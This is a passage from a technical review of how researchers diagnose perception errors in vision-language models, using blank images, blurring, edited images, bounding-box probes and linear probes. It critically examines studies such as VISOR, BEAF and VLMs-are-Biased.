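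The margin on the photograph had a rank correlation of 0.76 to 0.84 with whether the model wrongly answered "yes," compared with only 0.07 to 0.18 for the margin on the gray image. VISOR treats the photograph margin as a "visual signal" and the gray-image margin as the prior, and the study concludes that the visual signal accounts for attribute errors much better than the prior.

The first correlation is not evidence for that conclusion. The "visual signal" is the model's margin on the real image, including any contribution from the prior, and the model says "yes" exactly when this margin is positive. That margin would therefore predict the errors just as well if the prior had caused all of them. A fair comparison would use the difference between the two margins, which Zhang and colleagues themselves describe as the approximate contribution of the image.

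The same problem affects a supporting test. In 278 cases, the model favored "yes" with the gray image and "no" with the photograph. The study reports that none of these cases led to a false "yes," but this was guaranteed because the study had selected cases in which the model said "no." The cases do show that a photograph can overturn a prior.

The low correlation for the gray image is more informative, because it means the model's leaning without the image is a poor predictor of which questions it will get wrong. But a correlation only reflects differences between questions. If the prior added the same amount to "yes" every time, it could be necessary for every error and still have a correlation of zero. The prior also seems to matter more for some attributes than others. Averaged by word, the gray-image margin had a correlation of 0.42 with the error rate for colors and 0.03 for materials.

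VISOR's attempts to correct the errors are better evidence. VCD did not consistently help. For colors, error rates were unchanged in one of the study's tables and about 4 points higher in another. Error rates for materials did not change. For states, another class of attributes, they ranged from 0.2 points lower to about 4.6 points higher.

A second method, which the study calls calibration, says "yes" only if

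margin with photograph − γ × margin with gray image > 0

where γ is a weight fitted in advance. This cut the rate of false "yes" answers about colors by 11.6 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 16.2 for InternVL3.5-4B and 17.4 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as moving a badly placed threshold. But calibration is itself a weighted subtraction of the estimated prior. If γ is positive, it can only reverse a false "yes" when the gray image also favored "yes," which would mean that the prior had contributed to that error. The color results therefore fit a role for the prior better than the study's conclusion suggests.

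Calibration also made the models answer "no" more often in general. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's share of "yes" answers about colors fell from 55.6 to 43.7 percent. Its accuracy rose from 73.9 to 75.1 percent, but its F1 fell from 73.7 to 71.4 because it also lost some correct "yes" answers.

For materials, calibration did nothing for two of the models. In the third, LLaVA-1.5-7B, it reduced false "yes" answers by 7.2 points and increased false "no" answers by 7.1. It failed on the hardest words, rubber, paper and leather, because the gray image did not favor "yes" for these, so there was no prior toward "yes" to subtract.

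Some of the answers counted as material errors were correct. "Steel" had the highest rate of false "yes" answers for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 45.5 percent. That rate comes from 20 "yes" answers, and in 18 of them the object did look metallic. If those 18 aren't counted as errors, the rate is 4.5 percent. The rates for rubber, paper and leather stayed the same after this check, at 44.4, 41.9 and 26.0 percent.

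### "Visual" does not mean the vision encoder

For these remaining materials, VISOR diagnoses a failure of visual representation, but the study's measurements point to a stage after the vision encoder. Zhang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the 36 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's language model and, for each material, divided the size of the average margin by its spread across images. For the hard materials, this ratio was about 35 near layer 17 and less than 0.9 at the last layer.

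The ratio is an imperfect measure of evidence because it is also high when the margin is nearly the same for every image. Clearer support comes from a probe trained on the internal states at layer 28. Its rate of false "yes" answers about materials was 10.8 points lower than the model's, though its rate of false "no" answers was 5.6 points higher. Some of the needed information had therefore reached layer 28, but the final layers did not turn it into the right answer, so these errors are partly utilization failures.

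The study's most successful repair for materials changed the vision encoder. The researchers trained a small set of additional encoder weights for each of six material words, and the average rate of false "yes" answers in Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell from 38.1 to 23.9 percent. As with the blue banana, the success of this repair doesn't prove that the original fault was in the encoder.

### What models say about a black image

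Studies can also look at what a model writes when the image is blank. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) asked nine open models 1,000 questions about objects, positions, counts and general reasoning, with the original photograph and with a black image. In one case, a model given a black image wrote that some fruit probably came from a grocery store, "as indicated by the presence of a grocery bag."

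The latest version of the study sorts the 9,000 pairs of model and question by three measures:

- *Latent anomaly detection* measures how much more probable sentences such as "The image is completely black" become when the black image replaces the photograph. It takes the largest increase in average log-probability per token among six such sentences. Above 1.5, the model counts as having registered the black image.
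- The *visual necessity score* measures how much the model's predictions change. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(w) log [P(w)/Q(w)], where P(w) and Q(w) are the probabilities of token w with the photograph and with the black image. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. The score averages it over the 30 percent of positions where it is largest, and a score above 1.0 counts as dependence on the image.
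- The *response to the black image* either commits to an answer or refuses, according to a language model that acts as judge.

A pair that fails the first test counts as "perceptual blindness," and one that passes the first but fails the second counts as a "language shortcut." Pairs that pass both count as "visual sycophancy" if the model commits to an answer and "robust refusal" if it doesn't. The table uses plainer labels, and its last column gives the share of fabricated answers from an earlier version of the study.

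| Model | Refusal (%) | Fabricated answer (%) | Little dependence on image (%) | Black image not registered (%) | Fabricated, earlier test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 98.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92.7 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 96.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 66.0 | 4.3 | 29.7 | 0.0 | 70.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 55.2 | 40.1 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 95.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.9 | 25.5 | 27.5 | 0.1 | 72.4 |
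| Llama-3.2-11B | 44.5 | 34.3 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 78.8 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 18.4 | 40.2 | 39.8 | 1.6 | 58.5 |
| Pixtral-12B | 8.1 | 71.8 | 14.8 | 5.3 | 79.9 |
| Molmo2-4B | 0.1 | 31.9 | 25.2 | 42.8 | 32.0 |
| All nine | 47.8 | 28.1 | 18.6 | 5.6 | 75.9 |

The differences between models are large. Pixtral-12B fabricated an answer in 71.8 percent of cases, while the two Qwen3-VL models refused in 93 and 98 percent. Within the same generation, larger models fabricated more (40.1 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-72B against 25.5 for the 7B version, and 48.0 percent for the 90B Llama-3.2 against 34.3 for the 11B version). Hong and Quan suspect that changes in post-training explain Qwen3-VL's refusals, but they cannot separate these from other changes between the generations.

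The fabricated answers usually look like ordinary ones. Two people without a background in computer science coded a sample of the responses, and in 20 of the 25 fabrications they agreed on, the model answered directly without any hint that the image was blank.

### The correction

The last column differs so much from the others because of a flawed test. The earlier version of the test compared the probability of the model's own response to the black image with that of a prewritten refusal. The response counted as a fabrication if it was more probable than the refusal.

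The test is flawed because the model had built its response by choosing the most probable token at every step. Such a response is almost always more probable than a sentence someone else wrote, even when it is a refusal in slightly different words. The test counted 6,827 of the 6,828 pairs that reached it as fabrications, although 4,299 of them were refusals. Qwen3-VL-32B's fabrication rate came out at 98.9 percent, but it had invented an answer to only 1.1 percent of the questions.

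Hong and Quan have withdrawn their claim that training has eliminated refusal. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between accuracy and fabrication also reversed, from +0.60 to −0.65, so the more accurate models tend to fabricate less. An early abstract covering seven models gives 69.6 percent for "visual sycophancy" and no refusals, but those figures come from the same flawed test.

### What a black image can't diagnose

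Some of the corrected labels still go beyond what the measures support. Hong and Quan interpret "perceptual blindness" as a failure of the encoder, but the measure depends on which sentences the researchers choose. The share of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's cases that count as blindness rises from 0.1 percent with all six sentences to 96.3 percent with only "I cannot determine the answer from this image," even though the encoder is the same. Molmo2-4B's 42.8 percent may therefore reflect how the model describes images more than what it encodes.

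The study can also record a true answer as a hallucination. When asked whether there were skis in a black image, one model replied, "No, there are no skis in the image," and the study classified this hallucination as a language shortcut. If the model had added that the image was completely black, the reply would normally have counted as a refusal. Other questions can be answered from general knowledge, and the study counts those answers as commitments too.

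The results also depend on which blank image is used. With random noise instead of black, Pixtral-12B's fabrication rate fell from 71.8 to 33.5 percent, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rose from 25.5 to 46.2 percent. The yes-or-no margins in VISOR were more stable. Margins with a gray image had correlations above 0.90 with those from black, white or noise images. Using an unrelated photograph instead of a black image also changed fabrication rates. Before any sorting by the other measures, Molmo2-4B invented content for 99.4 percent of the questions with a black image and 37.1 percent with an unrelated photograph. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the rates were 14.2 and 37.8 percent.

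Most importantly, these results provide almost no information about errors on real images. Hong and Quan tested how well latent anomaly detection, the visual necessity score and the earlier probability comparison separate right from wrong answers about the original photographs. They scored 0.55, 0.56 and 0.49, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model had answered correctly from the photograph 69.9 percent of the time when it fabricated an answer about the black image, and 73.4 percent of the time when it refused. Fabricating an answer without evidence is still a fault, but it doesn't explain why the same model misreads a photograph.

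### Blurring only the relevant region

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred only the part of the picture that the question is about, whereas a black image removes everything. For "Is there a spoon in the image?", a program extracts the word "spoon," an object detector draws a box around the best match, and a second network traces the object's outline for blurring. The visual sensitivity index is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the blur. A sample with an index below 0.05 counts as insensitive.

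Across six models and three benchmarks, between 40 and 97 percent of samples were insensitive to blurring a region of the image. Blurring the whole image had a much larger effect. In a test of 200 samples with Qwen3-VL-8B, 41.5 percent were insensitive to the regional blur and 6 percent to the full blur.

To test whether the encoders detected the regional blur, Zhang trained a probe on each model's encoder to tell blurred from clean versions of 83 images on which Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive to the blur. The probes were right 72 to 79 percent of the time, while the models' top answer changed for only 2 to 11 percent of the images. Zhang calls the difference between the two figures, 66 to 71 points, the gap between encoder and language model. On this reading, the language model fails to use a change that the encoder detects.

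The measurements don't establish that. The probe detects blur, but a model can register that a spoon is blurry and still have the evidence that it is a spoon. A person would often notice the blur and give the same answer. The size of the gap is also misleading, because a probe that guessed at random would be right half the time and still produce a gap of about 40 to 48 points. The 83 images were chosen because one of the models hardly reacted to them, so we should expect few changed answers, at least from that model.

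Some of the insensitivity has a more ordinary explanation. Half of POPE's questions are about absent objects, yet the detector found a region to blur for more than 97 percent of the items. When the object is absent, that region must show something else, so blurring it gives the model no reason to stop saying "no." Qwen2.5-VL-7B also produced meaningless repeated text for 333 of the 500 POPE questions, and Qwen3-VL-8B did so for 141. Zhang excluded these responses when calculating accuracy but kept them in the sensitivity figures.

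Most of the insensitive answers were probably right, at least on POPE. Among the fifth of Qwen3-VL-8B's POPE answers that were least sensitive to the blur, 10.5 percent were wrong, compared with none in the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, a benchmark of basic visual distinctions, the most sensitive answers were wrong more often than the least sensitive ones, at 25.0 percent compared with 15.0 percent.

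The six models also tended to be insensitive to the same samples, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. Zhang attributes this to similar pretraining of their encoders. Another possibility is that blurring some pictures doesn't remove the information the answer depends on.

The index was more useful for multiple-choice questions in math and science, where Zhang blurred the whole image. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, low sensitivity separated wrong answers from right ones with scores of 0.85 and 0.87 on the same scale from chance to perfect, but those results come from only 34 and 46 questions. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the math score was 0.29, so its wrong answers tended to be the more sensitive ones.

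### When the image triggers the prior

The main limit of blanking an image is that it also removes any visual context that made the model expect a certain answer. A regional blur leaves the context in the rest of the scene in place. If the question is "What color is this banana?", the model can expect "yellow" without seeing anything. But if the question is "What color is this fruit?", the model may have no preference between "blue" and "yellow" when given a gray image. Its prior for "yellow" affects the answer only when it sees the photograph and recognizes a banana by its shape.

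Suppose this triggered prior adds 3 to "yellow" and the visible color adds 2 to "blue," as before. The margin for "blue" is −1 with the photograph and 0 with the gray image. The log-odds split then gives a prior of 0 and visual evidence of −1, as if the banana had looked yellow. An error caused by the prior therefore appears to be a failure of vision. VCD would make the error worse by lowering the margin to 2 × (−1) − 0 = −2.

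The same effect could be hidden in VISOR's results. The cut of a motorcycle jacket might make "leather" more likely whatever the jacket is made of, and the gray-image margin would not include that expectation. Edited images provide direct evidence that pictures can trigger priors in this way. Ding and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B to count parts of familiar things in pictures altered to show an unusual number. The model gave the familiar number for 16.6 percent of the items without the image and for 75.9 percent with it.

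## Edited images and follow-up questions

Editing one fact in a picture leaves the rest recognizable, so the context that triggers a prior stays in place. Both images in a counterfactual pair also come with the same question. If the model always picks its most probable answer and its two answers differ, the difference must come from the images.

Take the blue banana and a photograph of the same banana in yellow. Suppose again that the visible color adds 2 to the score of its own word and that the prior adds 3 to "yellow," whether the question or the banana's shape triggers it. The margin for "blue" over "yellow" is −2 − 3 = −5 for the yellow banana and 2 − 3 = −1 for the blue one. The prior lowers both margins by 3, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. The remaining difference of 4 shows that the model responded to the color, even though its answer was "yellow" both times.

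Most studies compare only the model's answers before and after the edit, which requires no access to its parameters. If the answer changes, something in the edit mattered, but an unchanged answer is as ambiguous as it is when the image is replaced with a blank one.

### Removing an object

In *BEAF*, Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024) removed objects from 500 MSCOCO photographs that POPE also uses. One network outlined the object and another painted background over it. People then discarded or repaired images that still showed traces of the object, such as a shadow or a cat's tail. This produced 1,727 edited images and, with the originals, 26,118 image-question pairs.

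Each question asks whether an object is in the image. For a removed object, the right answer changes from "yes" to "no." The first four columns of numbers show how models answered these questions, and the last shows how often an edit changed the answer about some other object. All values are percentages.

| Model | Right both times | "Yes" both times | "No" both times | Wrong both times | Changed answer about another object |
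|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32.6 | 61.3 | 6.0 | 0.1 | 5.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 24.3 | 72.0 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 6.4 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 33.5 | 51.3 | 14.6 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 11.1 | 84.4 | 4.2 | 0.3 | 6.1 |
| Shikra-7B | 52.7 | 31.2 | 15.7 | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 24.6 | 72.1 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 7.0 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 79.7 percent of the questions correctly, but it was right about both images in only 32.6 percent of the pairs. Shikra, whose training included object locations, did best. Newer models do much better on removed objects. In tests by Ding and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly said that 82.1 percent of them were absent when it was allowed a large number of visual tokens.

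Moon and colleagues call it "stubbornness" when a model gives the same answer before and after an image is edited. The word suggests that the language model isn't using the image, but as with POPE, the encoder may have learned which objects appear together. Moon and colleagues suspect the encoder in one case, where several models still mentioned people after the editors had removed everyone from the picture.

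The last column shows why changed answers need to be interpreted with caution. In one scene, removing a couch from the image caused Shikra to answer a question about a book incorrectly, even though the question wasn't about the couch.

### Changing a familiar thing

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) edited images of well-known things so that they contradict common knowledge. Their benchmark, VLMs-are-Biased, includes dogs with five legs, an Adidas-like logo with four stripes, and game boards with an extra row. The questions are neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Five leading models of early 2025 answered every question about unedited images correctly. On the edited images, their average accuracy was 17.1 percent, and 75.7 percent of their answers fit the familiar version instead. Accuracy on the edited animals was 2.1 percent. GPT-5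 later scored 30.7 percent across the benchmark.

People can see the edits. Participants who saw an edited animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 93.8 percent of the time. At 0.2 seconds, they were right 50.0 percent of the time and gave the animal's usual number 34.4 percent of the time.

The perfect scores on unedited images are limited evidence of accurate perception, because a model that recognizes a pig can say "four" without looking at its legs. In *CounterCount* (2026), which used a separate set of image pairs, the average accuracy of 16 models fell from 91.6 percent on normal images to 49.5 percent on edited ones, and most of the wrong answers gave the usual number. As with the blue banana, however, a familiar answer alone doesn't establish prior override.

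### How a picture triggers the prior

Like Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B gave the familiar count far more often with the edited images than without them. In the same test by Ding and colleagues, it gave that count for 63.6 percent of the items with the image and 6.6 percent without. The questions don't name the animal, so a model needs the picture to identify the familiar count.

This can mislead an evaluator who relies on a blank-image control. When Ding and colleagues replaced the edited pictures with gray ones, 94.6 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers changed. The model had based its answers on the image, as an evaluator would usually conclude from this result, but it had used the image mostly to identify the animal or logo.

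If recognition triggers the prior, making the subject harder to recognize should improve accuracy. Vo, Dang and colleagues removed the background, which for animals meant cropping the picture to the legs. Average accuracy rose from 17.1 to 38.1 percent, and the share of familiar answers fell from 75.7 to 35.1 percent. About half of the familiar answers that disappeared became correct and the rest became other wrong answers, so these models also had trouble counting. As with DO-Bench's closer views, the crop may also have helped by enlarging the legs. Tripling the resolution of the whole image raised accuracy only from 15.4 to 18.3 percent.

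*Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) describes a test that flipped images without enlarging them and replaced words such as "legs" with "ITEMs." On four of the benchmark's counting tasks, this raised accuracy and reduced familiar answers for all 14 models. Flipping preserves the visual details, so the improvement is good evidence that recognition had been causing errors, although the new wording may have contributed.

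By contrast, average accuracy fell to 12.6 percent when Vo, Dang and colleagues made the subject easier to recognize by writing its name, such as "Adidas," above the picture.

### Replacing the image with a description

Edited pairs test whether an answer follows the image, but they don't separate perception from reasoning. In an older approach, the model describes the image, and then the question is answered from the description alone. Qiao, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Prism*, gave the descriptions from many vision-language models to the same language model, GPT-3.5, so they treated differences in accuracy as differences in perception. If GPT-3.5 declined to answer for lack of clues, they counted a perception failure.

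On a benchmark of questions that require the image, accuracy was 54.5 percent with GPT-4o's descriptions and 38.1 percent with those of LLaVA-1.5-7B. LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has a larger language model, did no better, at 37.0 percent. When GPT-4o both wrote the descriptions and answered from them, it scored 61 percent, nearly the same as the 61.6 percent it scored when answering directly from the images.

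A poor description is weak evidence of a poor encoder, because the whole model produces the description and must select what to mention. GPT-4o scored 54.5 percent when its descriptions were tailored to the question and 48.4 percent when it was given a general instruction to describe the image, with the same encoder and images.

Ding and colleagues made a more direct comparison. Qwen3-VL-8B, using step-by-step reasoning, correctly answered 75.9 percent of geometry problems when given text written by people, 72.5 percent when given the images and 60.3 percent when given its own descriptions. The descriptions had evidently left out information that the model could use when it had the image. Counting every failure from a description as a perception failure would therefore attribute too many errors to vision.

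### Boxes, text and five outcomes

Ding and colleagues combine edited pairs with two follow-up questions in a protocol called See, Think, Use. The first is the box probe, a request for the model to draw a box around every instance of the object in question. For questions about whether an object is present, a box must sufficiently overlap the labeled object, or the model must draw no box if the object is absent. For counting questions, only the number of boxes has to be right.

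The second follow-up, the text probe, repeats the original question with a correct text in place of the image. The original answer and the results of the two probes together define five outcomes. The table gives the share of each outcome for Qwen3-VL-8B, which was limited to 256 visual tokens and answered without step-by-step reasoning.

| Outcome | Boxes | Answer from text | Answer from image | BEAF (%) | VLMs-are-Biased (%) |
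|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | right | either | right | 75.4 | 2.1 |
| Right without seeing | wrong | either | right | 10.7 | 2.1 |
| Seen, not used | right | right | wrong | 2.1 | 26.5 |
| Think error | right | wrong | wrong | not tested | 0.0 |
| See error | wrong | either | wrong | 11.8 | 69.3 |

The result of zero think errors means very little, because the text for the edited images names the subject, mentions the edit and states the count. The model only had to repeat a number, which it did every time.

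The protocol also measures how often the answers follow the boxes across a pair of images:

USE = P(the two answers differ | the boxes for the two images differ)

On BEAF, the boxes count as different if the model draws at least one in the original image and none after the removal. On VLMs-are-Biased, the number of boxes has to differ between the two images. Suppose the boxes differ for 40 of 100 pairs, and the model's answers differ for 5 of those 40. USE is then 5/40, or 12.5 percent. The calculation requires no list of correct answers.

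Qwen3-VL-8B's USE was 92.2 percent on BEAF but 10.9 percent on VLMs-are-Biased. Step-by-step reasoning raised the VLMs-are-Biased score only to 13.6 percent. When an edit added a leg or a stripe, the boxes often changed but the answer stayed the same.

USE counts any change of answer, including a change from one wrong number to another, and it doesn't require the differing boxes to be correct. However, incorrect boxes don't explain the low figure. When Ding and colleagues included only pairs with correct boxes for both images, it fell further, to 6.3 percent.

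The "seen, not used" group is the strongest evidence here for utilization failures. Qwen3-VL-8B drew the right number of boxes for 28.6 percent of the edited items, but it answered only about 7 percent of those correctly. If it draws five boxes on a five-legged pig, it is unlikely to be relying on an expectation that pigs have four legs. Some matches may be accidental, since the model could miss one leg and draw two boxes around another.

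### What a wrong box means

See errors are still the largest group on the edited images, at 69.3 percent. For InternVL3.5-8B, the figure is 88.6 percent. Taken at face value, these numbers suggest that most failures are in vision and only a minority are failures to use what the model saw.

But boxes, like answers, are outputs of the whole model. To draw them, the language model has to find each leg in the visual tokens and write its coordinates. The expectation that a pig has four legs could make it stop after the fourth box, and a prior override would then appear as a see error.

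A failed box probe doesn't prove that the evidence is missing either, because InternVL3.5-8B correctly answered questions about small objects that it failed to locate.

A larger budget of visual tokens helped much more with see errors on small-object questions than on edited images. For the small-object questions with wrong boxes, it raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 49.0 to 77.6 percent, as we'd expect if the coarse image had lost the details. For the edited images with wrong boxes, accuracy rose only from 3.0 to 7.6 percent. But the share of edited images with the right number of boxes rose from 28.6 to 43.7 percent, so some of the original see errors involved missing or weak visual evidence. For the rest, the probe can't distinguish an encoder that lost the fifth leg from a language model that didn't report it.

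A correct box is therefore more informative than a wrong one, which could come from any part of the model. A correct box is good evidence that the object's location reached the output, and so that the encoder and connector preserved it.

### Drawing boxes before answering

Ding and colleagues then put the model's own boxes into the prompt before asking the question. This made the answers follow the boxes much more often, as the USE figures show (in percent):

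| Model | BEAF, direct | BEAF, boxes first | VLMs-are-Biased, direct | VLMs-are-Biased, boxes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92.2 | 99.7 | 10.9 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.2 | 100 | 19.6 | 65.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.0 | 99.0 | 24.6 | 62.3 |

With the larger budget of visual tokens, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the edited images rose from 8.1 to 29.8 percent. InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy fell from 10.5 to 7.2 percent because it drew the right number of boxes for only 13.0 percent of the items, and its answers left out any leg that its boxes missed.

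Wrong boxes also lowered accuracy on BEAF, where Qwen3-VL-8B sometimes drew a box around an object that had been removed. On these questions, it correctly answered "no" 46.7 percent of the time when asked directly, but never when given its own boxes first. Across all removed objects, putting the boxes first lowered its accuracy from 82.1 to 70.9 percent.

The rise in USE from 10.9 to 60.9 percent may come more from reading than from vision. A list of five boxes contains the answer to "How many legs?" in text, so the model only has to count the entries. This makes the boxes a useful remedy, but the rise doesn't show that the model retrieves more from the visual tokens when it answers.

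In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on edited images, adding crops or magnified panels of the relevant region. The researchers already knew where the edit was, so the models didn't have to find it. On average, crops lowered accuracy by 0.9 points and magnified panels lowered it by 0.2.

The effect varied widely between models. With the better of the two aids, Claude Sonnet 4 gained 11.8 points and GPT-5 gained 4.5, while Qwen3-VL-8B lost 1.4. For counting, even the best aid lowered average accuracy by 3.1 points. The prompts reminded the models of the usual fact before asking the question, which probably strengthened the prior. Still, if the main problem were finding the right region, such precise help should have raised accuracy more.

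Telling a model to look carefully isn't enough either. Vo, Dang and colleagues asked their five models to locate each leg before counting, and accuracy on the edited animals rose only from 2.1 to 2.8 percent. Molmo-7B-D, which was trained to point at objects, reached 82.8 percent accuracy on these animals when it pointed. But it pointed on only about half of the benchmark's questions, and its overall accuracy on animals was 45.8 percent.

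### An attribution tree for factual questions

Some questions also require knowledge that no image contains, such as where a photographed moth is native. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, use a series of tests to sort answers to these questions. They used 4,863 questions about famous people, landmarks, logos and paintings, and 2,116 about animals and plants. They had already removed every question that any of their four models could answer when shown only a white image.

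The tests form a tree with five outcomes:

1. **Recognition.** The model has to say "yes" when asked whether the image shows the true entity, and "no" for three distractors of the same kind, such as other insects. If it gets any of the four wrong, the outcome is *unknown entity*.
2. **Degradation.** The researchers take images that passed and make them progressively worse with blur, noise, compression and lower resolution. The first version in which the model no longer recognizes the entity becomes an example of *visual-evidence failure*.
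3. **Answer.** If the model recognizes the entity in the original image and answers the factual question correctly, the outcome is *success*.
4. **Naming.** If the factual answer is wrong, the researchers name the entity in the question and ask again. A correct answer now means *unrecallable fact*, and another wrong one means *unknown fact*.

The table shows the range of each outcome across Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-11B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. It omits visual-evidence failures because the researchers created those themselves.

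| Outcome | Animals and plants (%) | People, landmarks, logos and paintings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 6.4–26.4 | 9.2–22.7 |
| Unrecallable fact | 13.0–21.3 | 14.4–21.0 |
| Unknown fact | 50.7–63.8 | 36.8–37.7 |
| Success | up to 20.8 | up to 34.9 |

For most of these errors, the models passed the recognition test but lacked the fact even when they had the name. A better encoder would probably not help with those errors.

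The recognition test is strict. A model that recognized every entity but wrongly said "yes" to each of the three distractors 10 percent of the time, independently, would pass only 0.9³, or about 73 percent, of the tests. The other 27 percent would count as unknown entities, which is as large as the highest share in the table. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues accordingly say that this label doesn't establish that the entity is absent from the model's internal states.

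Passing the test can be misleading too. Agreeing that a moth is a Pale Tussock Moth is easier than coming up with the name, especially if the three alternatives look different. A model that can only agree with the name may fail the original question and succeed once the question contains the name. The tree records this as an unrecallable fact, but the model may have only partly identified the moth until it was given the name. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues acknowledge that a model may pass even if its representation of the entity is too coarse to answer the factual question.

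### Predicting the outcome and routing help

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues also trained probes to predict each decision in the tree from the model's internal states, before it begins to answer. They scored them by the area under the precision–recall curve, on a scale up to 100. The score for random guessing depends on how common the outcome is. These are averages over the four models for the best type of probe:

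| Decision | Best probe | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized or not | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Unknown entity or visual-evidence failure | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Right or wrong answer after recognition | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Unknown or unrecallable fact | 53.5 | 49.8 |

Every visual-evidence failure is an artificially degraded image, and every unknown entity comes from an unedited one. A probe could therefore score 97.0 by detecting blur and noise, without any information about why recognition failed. The last probe hardly does better than guessing, so it is little help in deciding whether a model needs a fact or only a name.

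The researchers then used the predictions to choose what help GPT-5 would give the original model. For a predicted visual-evidence failure, GPT-5 produced a clearer version of the image. For an unknown entity, it identified and described the entity. For an unrecallable fact, it rewrote the question using the name the original model had given, and for an unknown fact, it added one to three relevant facts. The original model then answered again. Accuracy rose by 30.8 to 39.3 percentage points, for example from 6.3 to 45.6 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B on animals and plants.

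The branch for unknown facts contributed the largest share of the gain in most settings. In this branch, GPT-5 sees the question and writes facts relevant to it. If the question is where a moth is native, the most relevant fact is its native range, which is the answer. Much of the gain therefore comes from a stronger model's knowledge and doesn't confirm that the tree identified the original fault. The rewritten questions are a better test because they add no facts, but they contributed less of the gain in most settings.

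The gain is also measured against no help at all. Measuring what the routing contributes requires a comparison with the same kinds of help given to questions chosen at random. Ding and colleagues made this comparison, with extra computation as the help. On the geometry problems, they gave Qwen3-VL-8B more visual tokens or more reasoning according to which stage had failed, and it answered 72.0 percent correctly. Accuracy was 63.7 percent with the same mix of help assigned at random and 56.0 percent with the two kinds of help swapped. On the edited images, where neither kind helped much, accuracy was 7.5 percent with matched help, 7.0 percent with random help and 9.3 percent with swapped help. The diagnosis was therefore useful for geometry, although the researchers needed the correct answers to make it.

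## Reading the image's content out of internal states

Probes and the logit lens read the vectors inside the model, so they can detect that "blue" reached a certain point even if the model answers "yellow." Boxes, descriptions and follow-up answers, by contrast, pass through the whole model before a researcher sees them.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each number in a vector h by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability:

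score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b
P(blue) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Suppose a vector had only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the probe had weights 1.5 and −0.5 and a constant of −1. The score would be 3 + 0.5 − 1 = 2.5, which gives "blue" a probability of about 92 percent. To find the weights, researchers run the model on many images whose colors they know and adjust only the probe. They then test the probe on other images. If it predicts their colors well, the vectors contain something that reliably correlates with the color.

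An image produces hundreds of vectors, so researchers must also choose what to give the probe. They can average the vectors from all the patches, use only those inside a hand-drawn box around the banana, or let the probe learn which patches to weight most.

### How the logit lens works

The logit lens requires no training, because it reuses the matrix that turns the language model's final vectors into logits. Applying this matrix to a vector from an earlier layer ranks every token in the vocabulary. For visual tokens from a photographed plate, Veikherman and colleagues found that the top-ranked tokens in LLaVA's early layers were uninformative, but that "plate," "white" and "round" appeared from the middle layers on. For a hat and a bowl, the object's name ranked first in the earliest layers.

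The logit lens can't read the encoder's output because the encoder's vectors differ in length and organization from the language model's. It can also miss content that the language model stores in a form unlike its output vocabulary, though a trained probe might still find it.

### What a successful reading rules out

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained probes on the encoder's output, the connector's output and the language model's output. Each location narrows down where the model could have lost a fact:

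| Where the reading succeeds | Possible tools | What it rules out | What could still cause the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder output | Probe | Loss in the encoder | Connector or language model |
| Connector output | Probe or logit lens | Loss in the encoder or connector | Language model |
| Visual tokens at a later layer | Probe or logit lens | Loss anywhere up to that layer | Failure to retrieve the fact, or a stronger prior |

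Successfully reading the color out of the internal states shows only that the encoder did not lose it. The encoder may still be at fault in the counterfactual sense, because it may have represented the color so faintly that a better encoder would have corrected the answer.

A probe's failure to find a fact in a model's internal states doesn't by itself show that the fact is absent. In the standard design, visual tokens get all their information about the image through the encoder and connector, so if one probe fails on the encoder's output and another succeeds at a later layer, the first probe was probably inadequate. Later layers may also make a fact easier to read by combining patches. Takishita, Gala and colleagues found in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* that CLIP, a common type of encoder, already provides information that the language model can readily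 use, and that the language model can make up for some of CLIP's weaknesses.

Readings from the last position are harder to interpret because that vector also contains information from the question. A probe there could get "yellow" from the word "banana" in the question. Visual tokens that come before the question don't have this problem.

### NoLan's check of the encoder

In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) checked whether LLaVA-1.5's image encoder detects objects that the full model gets wrong. They took the random POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 answered incorrectly. The image encoder comes from CLIP, which has a matching text encoder, so they didn't need to train a probe. They encoded a phrase such as "A photo of a chair" and measured how similar its vector was to the image's.

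The table compares their results with those of a rule that always answers "present." Calculating that rule's scores requires the share of questions about present objects, which the published figures imply was about 82 percent.

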